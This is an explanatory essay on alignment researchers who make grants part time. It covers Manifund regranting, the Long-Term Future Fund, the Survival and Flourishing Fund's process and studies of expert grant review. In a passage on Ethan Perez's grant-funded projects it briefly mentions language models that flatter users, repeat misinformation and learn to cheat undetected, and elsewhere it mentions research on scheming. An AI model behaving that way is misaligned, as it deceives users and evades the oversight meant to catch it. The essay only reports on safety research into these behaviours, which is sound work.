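# Alignment researchers who also make grants part time

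## How alignment researchers come to hold grant money

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of this work is experimental. One researcher might train a language model to hide a bad habit and then test whether a colleague's methods can uncover it. Another might trace which internal computations lead a model to a given answer, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Others work on theory, using mathematics and idealised agents. The big AI companies employ many alignment researchers, and many of the others depend on philanthropic grants. A small number of researchers, inside and outside the companies, also help decide who gets those grants, spending a few hours a week or a month on it while keeping their research jobs.

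Donors like giving grant budgets to alignment researchers because the researchers know the field. But reviewing applications takes time away from research, and the field is so small that the applicants are often people the researcher knows. Judging when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks requires some care about who counts as a researcher, because charity directors, investors and forecasters hold budgets that look the same.

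### Who pays, and why they delegate

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the giving of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, accounted for another $35 million. Governments also fund projects. The British government's AI Security Institute chose 60 from more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, and says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them.

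Foundations usually spend money on this scale by hiring program officers, full-time employees who find, assess and oversee grants. Manifund (2025) told donors that good ones are hard to find in AI safety because their time is valuable elsewhere. Anyone who knows the field well enough could be doing the work directly. A donor can instead give such a person a budget and ask for a few hours a month, an arrangement Manifund calls a "part-time program officer, as a service". This gives the donor some of the expert's knowledge without taking the expert out of the field.

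A year later, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) added that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. The reasoning is that every grantmaker sees only part of the field and funds the best of it first. A professional with tens of millions to spend eventually ends up funding mediocre projects, while a researcher who knows two or three promising people can start with them. This works only if the professionals would have missed those people. Otherwise the grant has little counterfactual value, meaning that much the same would have happened without it. Manifund seemed aware of the problem in 2025, when it asked for small grants within a person's own network and mostly avoided inviting people who already made grants elsewhere. It loosened the second rule for the 2026 programme, welcoming grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and similar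 funders on the grounds that they too come across projects their employers cannot fund (Manifund 2026). Manifund also asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its running costs, so it has a financial interest in persuading them that regranting works.

A different defence came from Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for work on global catastrophic risks that closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he accepted that dedicated staff are better at getting through large numbers of small applications, but he worried that full-time grantmaking harms a person's judgement. He argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time in contact with technical work or with building organisations. Few of them have deep views on any area without many years of earlier experience in it, so they find it hard to back an idea that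 others overlook or look down on, and their past commitments make it hard to change course. The fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for. Parikh's experience running the fund gives his testimony some weight, but it appears in a post explaining why he and his colleagues were stopping, and one of his reasons was that they had more valuable things to do with their time. Experts are hard to hire full time because their other work is valuable, and part-time grantmaking also takes them away from that work.

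### Fund managers, regrantors and evaluators

Researchers hold grant money in three distinct ways, and the differences matter for almost everything else about the arrangement.

A fund manager belongs to a small team that assesses applications to a pooled fund and votes on them. A proposal that one manager favours can fail if the rest of the team scores it low. Adam Gleave was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund while he was a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley. In 2021 he wrote up the case for giving $60,000 to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist moving into alignment research. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the team, stayed out of that vote because he was working with Shimi. Parikh wrote that legal and reputational risk to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund, also came to shape what he was willing to consider. He doesn't say how many hours managers worked,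 only that they gave grantmaking "a minority of their time". When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and handled about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year (Bergal 2023, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*). By early 2023 it was receiving 90 applications a month.

A regrantor has a personal budget from a donor or platform and decides alone which grants to recommend from it. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, is a regrantor at Manifund. In February 2026 he gave $200,000, without a committee vote, to Forethought, a group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, after asking it to apply. Manifund's staff handle the contracts and the payment, and the money can reach the recipient within a week of the recommendation. Most of the oversight comes after the grant is made. The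 regrantor's reasons appear on a public page, and Manifund raises the budgets of regrantors whose grants turn out well. In 2025 it gave each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 and hoped they would spend at least five hours a month on regranting.

An evaluator ranks or recommends grants and leaves the decision to the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators recommenders. For each application, a recommender draws up a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might estimate that a project's first $50,000 would do a lot of good and that anything past $200,000 would do almost none. The recommenders argue with one another and revise their functions. Tallinn, as the funder, draws up similar functions for the recommenders, based on how far he wants to defer to each, and software combines the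 two sets into proposed grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that he can then adjust the amounts.

An evaluator therefore can't decide on a grant alone, but can still move more money than a regrantor. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, and the round recommended $34.33 million, an average of nearly $3 million each. The company that runs the process also has a say, and in 2026 it acknowledged that it had not facilitated some of the grants its evaluators recommended. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer on AI, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he put in well over the required time in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting. Few of the recommenders the fund named in 2025 were alignment researchers by profession. Richard Ngo is a clearer example of a researcher in this role. He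 works independently and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026 and uses much the same procedure.

Ngo is also a Manifund regrantor, and it is not unusual to hold two roles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 "speculators", who approve fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. They are effectively regrantors, and their combined budget of about $20 million is several times what Manifund's regrantors have given since their programme began.

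### From a volunteer committee to personal budgets

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, started the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, when few other funders were making grants in AI safety. When the fund took questions from the public in December 2020, it described its managers, Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Bergal and Gleave, as volunteers. Habryka said then that if a new organisation's budget grew to $1 million a year, the team would not have the capacity to evaluate it well enough to justify funding it. Gleave was more hopeful about growing into larger grants, but said that the effort of coordinating more people had held the team back. So the fund kept to small, early grants, partly by preference and partly because a few people with other jobs could assess them.

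In 2021 the team tried out guest managers, who served temporarily under close supervision. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, was one of the first three. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million, more than the fund had spent in all of 2020. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. By then Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, and the team had four permanent managers and five guests, only some of whom did alignment research. EA Funds, the part of the Centre that housed the fund, counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over the fund's lifetime.

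Regranting has a separate origin. Manifund credits the idea to the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which tried it in 2022, the year the exchange collapsed. Manifund started its own programme for AI safety in 2023. At the launch, it said grants would be faster because one person, rather than a committee, would be responsible for each budget. Gleave and Hubinger both took budgets. In August 2023 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and three other regrantors gave the first $143,000 to Timaeus, an alignment research group that Manifund now considers its greatest success.

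By July 2026, 22 regrantors had given away $5.1 million in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public index of every grant in the programme. The 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to the middle of 2026, accounts for $2.0 million and 146 grants. Grants in that cycle averaged about $14,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025.

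### Which of them are working researchers

A working researcher here means someone whose main job is doing or directly supervising alignment research. This excludes people who run an organisation or make grants full time, however much they know. The distinction follows from the donor's reasons for delegating. If the benefit is the grantmaker's daily contact with technical work and the drawback is the time taken from their research, both depend on the grantmaker still being active in research.

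Manifund announced ten regrantors for 2025. Three do not appear in its index of grants for the cycle: Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, Tamay Besiroglu of the start-up Mechanize, and Aidan O'Gara of Longview, who was already a professional grantmaker. Others who were not in the announcement also joined as regrantors. The table sorts everyone who gave more than a token sum. Its amounts are totals of rounded entries in the index.

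| Regrantor | Main job during the cycle | Classification | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind | Working researcher (team lead) | $450,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | Working researcher | $120,000 |
| Ethan Perez | Leads an alignment team at Anthropic | Working researcher (team lead) | $110,000 |
| Joel Becker | Technical staff at METR, later Anthropic | Borderline | $350,000 |
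| Marius Hobbhahn | Heads Apollo Research | Borderline | $83,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | Heads MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers | Organisation head | $215,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Partner at Arb Research, a consultancy | Organisation head | $168,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | Researcher at the AI Futures Project | Forecaster | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, later the AI Futures Project | Other staff | $100,000 |
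| Alexandra Bates | – | Unclassified | $100,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Former hedge fund manager, now a statistician at Mechanize | Investor | $95,000 |
| Austin Chen | Founder of Manifund | Organisation head | $92,000 |

Nanda and Perez count as researchers here because they supervise research directly, though team leads also spend a good deal of their time managing. A definition limited to people who run their own experiments or write their own proofs would probably exclude them both and leave almost no one but Ngo. That seems too strict, because someone who reads drafts and argues over results every day has the contact with research that donors say they want.

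Hobbhahn is harder to classify. He runs a company, which would group him with Kidd and Leech, but he still co-authors Apollo's papers on scheming, the possibility that an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. He planned to spend his budget on individuals who study scheming. Gleave was clearly a working researcher in 2020, but he would be similarly hard to classify today because he heads FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Becker is also hard to classify, because METR measures what AI systems can do, and whether that counts as alignment research depends on how broadly one defines the field.

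Regrantors who were clearly working researchers directed about $680,000 of the cycle's $2.0 million, or about a third. Including the two borderline cases raises the share to about 56 per cent. Nanda and Becker together gave about two-fifths of the total, and Nanda's single grant to Forethought was a tenth of it, so claims about how "researcher regrantors" behave rest on very few people. Nor are the programme's successes straightforward evidence in favour of researchers, since the other three who backed Timaeus in 2023 were Kidd, Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg, an engineer who helped to build Manifund.

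### Opposite bets in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund no longer has a team. Its managers decided to spend about three-quarters of the remaining $3.7 million on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to pass the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Some of them plan to keep making grants part time through other organizations. The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who used to run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and EA Funds set out to hire a full-time associate to work with him. Parikh is a part-time adviser. As a precedent for full-time leadership, EA Funds cites its Animal Welfare Fund, which grew quickly after its leader went full time. No grant from the new fund was public by 1 November, so its record can't yet be compared with the volunteers' record.

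Manifund, by contrast, wants to raise at least $2 million for 2026, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a track record and $50,000 each to 20 others. In September it named more than thirty people it would like as regrantors. It said that many had agreed, but that it did not know whether many others were interested. The list includes Nanda, Perez, Hubinger and Ngo, but organisation heads, investors and policy specialists outnumber working researchers. Manifund's entry in its own funder bulletin of 1 November still named no regrantors for the 2026 programme.

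Employees of AI companies have become rich enough to be donors themselves, and Manifund now wants some of them to fund part or all of their own grant budgets. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* invites anyone with at least $50,000 to give, and offers to handle contracts and payments. The researcher Leo Gao has already tried a version of this, and Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports ten grants of $10,000 from him, mostly for technical work. Researchers who spend their own money don't answer to a donor, but grantmaking still takes time from their research, and the applicants are still their colleagues.

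## Do researchers judge proposals in their own field better?

Whether they give away their own money or a donor's, researchers are useful as grantmakers only if they choose better than someone else would. The main reason to expect this is their technical judgment, and the argument needs three premises. First, proposals must differ in value in ways that only a technical reader can see; otherwise anyone could rank the applicants from their CVs. Second, current researchers must see those differences best; otherwise a donor could hire a former researcher as a program officer. Third, a full-time grantmaker must be unable to get the same benefit by asking for advice; otherwise the donor could pay a researcher for an hour's reading and leave the decision to someone else.

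"Technical judgment" also covers several different skills, including finding flaws in an experiment, predicting which line of work will matter in five years, and judging whether a particular person will get the work done. A researcher can be very good at one of these and no better than an informed outsider at the others, so it helps to know which skill a given grant decision relied on.

### Assessment and trust in one pair of grants

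In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, gave $400,000 from his Manifund budget to projects supervised by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. According to the public Manifund application, eleven full-time collaborators were working on four projects and needed money for computing. Eight came from the SERI MATS training programme (now MATS) and three from universities.

One project looked for failures caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. The team had already found models flattering users and repeating users' misinformation back to them. A second project tested whether people judge an answer better after reading AI-written arguments for and against it. A third tried to make a model's written reasoning match how it reaches its answers. The fourth tried to build models that respond to a penalty for cheating by learning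 to cheat undetected.

A technical reader could ask whether the flattery comes from the human ratings or from ordinary text the model learned from earlier, and whether the experiments can distinguish the two. The project is worth less if they can't. The reader could also point out that Perez's earlier success with debate held only when the models could quote from a trusted document, so there was a real risk that debate in free-form text would fail.

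Aschenbrenner's public note has little of this. He called the projects "worthwhile empirical research directions in my opinion" and did not discuss them one by one. Most of the note is about the people involved. He respected Perez and thought he was very good at getting things done. He guessed that the MATS participants were fairly junior, so much of the benefit might come from training them. He put "a lot of weight" on the fact that Perez seemed "really bullish". Perez had contacted him only a couple of days earlier to say that the team was short of computing credits.

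The second grant came in October and used up the remaining $200,000 of Aschenbrenner's budget. By then Perez could report two papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One was about flattery, and the other extended training on human feedback to models that handle images as well as text, which was not among the four projects in the application. That is a good use of a grant to a productive supervisor, but at least some of the money went to work that Aschenbrenner could not have assessed when he first gave it.

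On the public evidence, the decision rested mostly on trust in Perez. Some of that trust may have been technical, since it takes some knowledge of the field to recognise that his earlier work was good, but a program officer could have learned that from a few phone calls. Perez's enthusiasm is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every applicant is enthusiastic. It is informative only if he is pickier than most about what he supervises, and judging that means judging Perez rather than the projects. Aschenbrenner may have thought hard about all four projects and written little of it down, as people do when a decision is urgent. Even so, the grants aren't evidence that researchers pick better proposals. Perez himself reported the good results, in an update that also explained what he would do with more money.

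### Are close reviewers better informed, or just kinder?

Alignment grants are too few and too recent for a good statistical test. Medical research has far more of them and keeps better records.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1992 to 2005. Committees of active scientists score these applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score. Li knew who had attended each meeting, and she counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

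Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The grants average $1.7 million, and applicants have usually done much of the research before they apply. She could therefore match each application to papers that the same person published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and count the citations those papers later received. Reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more, so Li compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited and looked at how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, but the two groups have similar records as scientists.

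Li found that close reviewers were both biased towards applicants in their own area and better informed about them. Bias should help these applicants whatever the quality of their work, whereas better information should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3 per cent of the average chance. Bias accounted for about 0.5 points, the same benefit as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees with a close permanent member were also over 50 per cent more responsive to quality. An extra 100 future citations went with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding when a permanent member was close, compared with 0.67 points when none was.

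In her 2013 draft, Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated these applicants as strangers. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer papers and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concluded a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 per cent.

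The 3 per cent gain is small, but it comes from a narrow comparison. Every reviewer in the data was a scientist in a related area, so the figure measures what a committee gains from having someone very close to the work as well as people fairly close to it. A donor choosing between a researcher and a generalist faces a much wider gap in knowledge.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The team ran a real grant competition on diseases of the hormone system at an American medical school and assigned proposals to evaluators at random. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. The proposals were anonymous, and the evaluators worked alone without knowing who the others were. The team measured closeness by comparing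 the standard subject keywords for each proposal with those for the evaluator's own publications. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower out of ten than the most distant evaluators did (the estimates were 0.86 and 1.1, depending on the controls). One point is more than a third of the standard deviation of all the scores, which was 2.6.

Their explanation is that experts notice more in a proposal than other people do, and that many of the extra things they notice are flaws. The team had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they could not check directly whether the harsher evaluators were right. They did find indirect evidence that these evaluators were right among the best proposals, where the close experts seemed to notice subtle differences that the larger group missed. In *Tough Crowd*, Joshua Krisch reported a similar finding by Stephen Gallo and his colleagues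 that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

The conflict with Li is smaller than it looks, because "close" means different things in the two studies. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were, and counted as close if they had cited an applicant's earlier work. In the medical school competition, evaluators were close to a proposal's topic and did not know who had written it. An expert who criticizes flaws in an anonymous proposal might well forgive the same flaws in one from a scientist whose papers she relies on. Boudreau and colleagues also point to the hidden names, and to the open discussion in NIH committees, where one member can argue for an applicant in front of the rest. They add that the scientists whom committee members cite may be unusual in other ways. Neither study varied both anonymity and closeness, so this explanation is plausible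 but still needs a test.

A regrantor is in much the same position as Li's reviewers. The regrantor sees the applicant's name, may have built on the applicant's work, and expands their own area by making the grant. We should therefore expect regrantors to be both better informed about proposals in their area and more biased towards them. The bias could easily exceed what Li measured, because the NIH already bars applicants' co-authors, colleagues, advisers and former students from reviewing their proposals, so her estimate excludes any favouritism from those people.

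### Which kinds of judgment hold up

Li had only the committees' collective decisions, but Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) had individual scores. Their paper, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, covers 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted between 2012 and 2018 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science. They used language models to measure how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Across all evaluators, the scores poorly predicted later publications, citations and attention outside academia. The scores strongly predicted all these outcomes only when the evaluator knew the proposal's subject well.

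This is the best support for the idea that only a technical reader can judge a proposal's worth, but it also narrows the idea. Evaluators who knew the particular subject made better forecasts. Those who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the funding decisions, but their forecasts were no better. So being a distinguished alignment researcher is not much of a qualification for judging alignment proposals in general. Neel Nanda may have had excellent reasons for his grant to Forethought, which works on how the world should handle superintelligence, but his skill at interpreting the insides of neural networks can't have contributed much to them.

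The studies give less support to the premise that active researchers see the differences best. Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise by what a person had published, so a scientist who had left the laboratory a year earlier for a job at a foundation would have counted as just as much of an expert. The evidence therefore favours grantmakers who know the subject, but doesn't show whether they still need to be doing research. Knowledge probably goes out of date quickly in alignment, where the systems under study change every few months, and that would favour active researchers, but none of these studies measured how fast it happens.

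The experts' low scores were generally accurate, but their highest scores were often far too high. A preference for novel research did not seem to be the cause. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, or deliberately promote weak proposals close to their own work, but they did not test these explanations. The whole study warrants some caution because the foundation did not assign proposals at random and the team could observe results only for funded proposals, although they used a statistical correction for the missing results.

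If experts' criticism is more reliable than their praise, closeness to a field mainly helps them spot technical errors. The low scores from close evaluators in the medical school competition also fit this. Predicting which good project will matter most is harder. Lab Manager reported a study in which Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues looked at NIH projects ranked in the top 20 per cent. Reviewers could tell these from proposals in the bottom half, but within the top 20 per cent their rankings were very poor predictors of which projects would be cited most. Franzoni and colleagues, who read the NIH evidence slightly differently, say that committee rankings predict results for the top proposals but only weakly for those near the funding cut-off. On either reading, experts are of limited help with close decisions, where a donor would most want their advice.

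Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did badly, and a straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one. The team could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Close experts showed no sign of being more welcoming to novel proposals than distant experts were. This counts against part of Caleb Parikh's case for part-time grantmakers, which was that people in contact with technical work are more willing to back ideas that others look down on. But everyone in the competition was a scientist, and full-time grantmakers might have marked the novel proposals down even more.

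The medical school competition hid applicants' names, so reviewers couldn't judge the people applying. Li's close reviewers knew the applicants' earlier work, and their better decisions may have come partly from knowing who was reliable. Her data can't separate that from a better reading of the proposal. If that knowledge accounted for much of their advantage, Aschenbrenner's trust in Perez looks more like ordinary good reviewing than it did at first, although it still wouldn't count as technical assessment.

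The studies are also hard to apply to alignment because they measure success mainly by publications and citations. An expert who shares her field's tastes will be good at predicting what the field will cite. But donors to alignment research want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and alignment researchers disagree about which methods would do that. A regrantor could predict her colleagues' citations perfectly and still fund work that doesn't reduce the risk.

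### Could a full-time grantmaker just ask?

The argument is weakest here because the experts in Li's data did not make decisions alone. Up to three reviewers first assess an NIH application, and then the committee discusses it and votes. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, subject experts' scores influenced funding decisions more than other people's scores did, so the foundation could evidently tell whose opinion to trust. Both funders benefited from expertise without letting any one expert control the money.

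In Li's simple model, a funder is considering a proposal of unknown quality *Q* and could otherwise do *U* units of good with the same money. An impartial adviser recommends the proposal if she expects *Q* to be greater than *U*. An adviser who works in the same area gets an additional private benefit, *B*, if the proposal wins, so she recommends it whenever she expects *Q* to be greater than *U* − *B*. If the money could do 10 units of good elsewhere and her private benefit is worth 2, she will recommend a project that she expects to do only 9, and the funder can't tell that recommendation from an honest one. The funder still gains from following her advice when *B* is small, because she knows more than the funder does, but does better to ignore her when *B* is above some level.

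A regrantor both advises and funds, so nobody else can disregard her advice when her bias gets too large. A platform can refuse to renew her budget, but only after she has spent it. On this model, letting her decide alone removes a safeguard without adding any information she couldn't have supplied as an adviser.

Taking advice is more complicated in practice than in the model. An adviser's bias remains even when somebody else approves the grant, and Li told the American Economic Association that a funder who wants people's information without their conflicts of interest has "a much harder problem". Advice also takes time. Aschenbrenner acted within days, and a full-time grantmaker would probably have been slower if she had to find and brief an adviser, but not if she already knew whom to call.

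A more serious difficulty is that criticism persuades people more easily than praise. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other people's. They lowered their scores after seeing critical ones more readily than they raised them after seeing favourable ones. If a program officer consults four researchers about a strange proposal, their opinions may drift towards the most negative of the four, especially if they see one another's comments. A researcher with her own budget can fund the proposal without needing the others to agree.

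This is the strongest reason to let researchers decide as well as advise. But letting them decide protects their enthusiasm, and Franzoni and colleagues found that experts' very positive opinions are the most likely to be badly wrong. Some donors may accept that, because if one small grant in twenty leads to something important, it hardly matters that the regrantor overrated the other nineteen. Franzoni and colleagues measured how far projects ended up from their predicted rank on average, which is a poor test of a strategy that depends on rare successes. But a donor who takes this view is paying for variety and boldness, and shouldn't expect the researcher's technical knowledge to make most of the grants good.

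### When one person decides alone

Science funders rely on committees partly because individual reviewers disagree so much. Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created the NIH's review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed. In the competition that Boudreau and colleagues ran, differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators 19 per cent.

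Harsh scoring matters less for a regrantor than for a committee, because a regrantor who thinks poorly of every proposal still has $100,000 to give away and will fund the ones she ranks highest. But the ranking also depends heavily on the person. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest expert for each, proposals moved by an average of 32 places from their rank under the full group of evaluators. Some evidence suggests the close experts were right, at least about the best proposals. Even so, a donor who replaces one regrantor with another should expect to fund quite different work.

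The quality of decisions also varies. Li estimated that in the worst quarter to third of NIH committees, better applications were less likely to win funding. She notes that these committees may have been pursuing other goals associated with fewer citations, such as helping new scientists. An NIH meeting has about 30 reviewers on average. If groups of that size can differ so much, individual regrantors probably differ more, and a donor who sees a handful of grants from each of them every year will struggle to tell which ones choose good grants.

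An applicant turned down by one regrantor can go to the next, and needs only one yes. This helps unusual projects that a committee would vote down, but it also means that regrantors' errors don't average out as a committee's do. A project's funder is often the regrantor who thinks most highly of it, so overestimates lead to grants while more sceptical opinions have no effect. The problem is likely to be worst when that regrantor also works on the project's topic, because the person best placed to find its flaws then has the most reason to want it to succeed.

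Funders in a large field can reduce the bias that comes from knowing an applicant by finding an expert who knows the subject but not the applicant, or by removing names from proposals. Both are harder in alignment, because the few people who understand a particular method well have often read one another's drafts and would recognise most proposals about it without seeing a name.

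## Finding grants through mentoring and daily work

Alignment researchers read one another's drafts, which makes impartial review harder but also leads them to grants that other funders would find late or miss. They hear about projects from students, co-authors and friends at other labs before anyone writes an application. Investors call opportunities that reach them this way "dealflow", and AI safety donors have borrowed the word. Dealflow affects which proposals a grantmaker sees, and technical judgment helps her choose among them.

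### From a conversation to a payment

Suppose a researcher mentors a student for three months. She sees how he reacts when an experiment fails, whether he finishes things, and how many of the ideas in their joint paper were his. He would find it hard to convey this on an application form, and a program officer would find it hard to check. At one of their weekly meetings, he mentions that he could try his method on a much larger model if he had $15,000 for computing. If she has a regranting budget, she can offer him the money right then, before he has thought of asking anyone. He posts a short proposal, she recommends the grant, and the platform pays him within days. Manifund (2025) contrasted this approach with that of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly wait for people to apply.

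Some of Neel Nanda's grants look similar. His Manifund record includes $16,047 of computing for four scholars in the MATS training programme who wanted to scale up a promising method before a conference deadline. Manifund encourages such grants. In 2025 it told regrantors that it was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS itself than by his grants to his own MATS mentees, who had less money and were less visible to other funders. However, mentors may overrate their own mentees.

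Supervising experiments is the only part of this process that needs a working researcher, because someone who couldn't follow the work would learn much less from watching it. The head of a training programme or the manager of a shared office may hear that somebody needs money more often than a researcher who spends the day writing code. Manifund seemed to agree when it said that regrantors' jobs should ideally bring them leads, for instance because they are "more of a manager than a researcher". Offering money early takes a budget and the authority to approve a grant alone. Manifund's staff make the quick payments, and they would pay just as quickly on the recommendation of a regrantor with no technical knowledge.

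A former employer or flatmate can tell whether someone is reliable, but usually only a researcher can judge whether that person's half-finished idea is any good.

### How Timaeus got its first money

Jesse Hoogland studied theoretical physics and co-founded a health technology start-up before moving into AI safety. He went through two rounds of MATS under Hubinger, according to Timaeus, the organisation he went on to lead. In 2023 he and three colleagues asked for money to spend six months testing a new research agenda, developmental interpretability. Most interpretability researchers study a finished model, but Hoogland's team wanted to watch the model's internal structure form during training. They suspected that much of it appears in sudden shifts, comparable to water freezing, and hoped to detect these shifts with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. In their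 Manifund proposal, they promised papers on small models and, by the end, a clear idea of whether the agenda was worth pursuing.

Four regrantors gave the project $143,200, most of it from Hubinger. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson (2025) called this "the sweet spot for regranting". He argued that a donor could learn from public sources that Hubinger was a good researcher, but needed a regranting programme to use Hubinger's private knowledge of other people's projects. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff, and he described his views as low-confidence. According to Manifund, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money from their own budgets because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. The fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, was running a crypto fund at the time.

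Hoogland told Richardson that this was the team's first research funding and that they "could start months earlier than we otherwise would have". He was also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had helped a good deal with later funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn. As Timaeus grew, it asked for another $670,000 through Manifund in 2024 but received $80,680, so it relied on larger funders for the rest. Coefficient Giving gave it two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, and in July Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant ever.

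The research went fairly well too. Hoogland reported to Manifund that the theory's main predictions had held up in several settings, and he considered the project a major success. He added that helping people understand neural networks was not enough and that the team now had to "move the needle on alignment". In its 2024 proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus also qualified its original idea, writing that larger models do not go through the sharp transitions seen in small ones but do develop in stages that the same tools can detect. The proposal listed four projects on practical safety problems. By Hoogland's final update in August 2026, the team had not built the planned detector for hidden behaviours or started the study of jailbreaks. Ideas from the other two projects had gone into published papers, which is a reasonable return on an eighth of the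 money requested.

The grant probably depended less on Hubinger's private knowledge than Richardson's account implies. The team had already published its agenda and run a summit with about 40 people in the room and 140 online, so a diligent program officer could have found it. In a note on Richardson's review, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should pay for them. If Chen remembers correctly, the regrantors knew the project well, but it lacked someone willing to fund it first. Having mentored Hoogland presumably made that easier for Hubinger, and his standing as a researcher made it easier for the others to follow.

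### Was it a 53-fold return?

In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the platform's staff ask what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. They credit Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, which they consider conservative because about half of the founding team seems to have come from Timaeus. They then compare that amount with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

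- $160 million × 20% = $32 million
- $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53
- $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund's entire regranting budget to date was $5.2 million, so on this reckoning one early grant more than paid for the whole programme.

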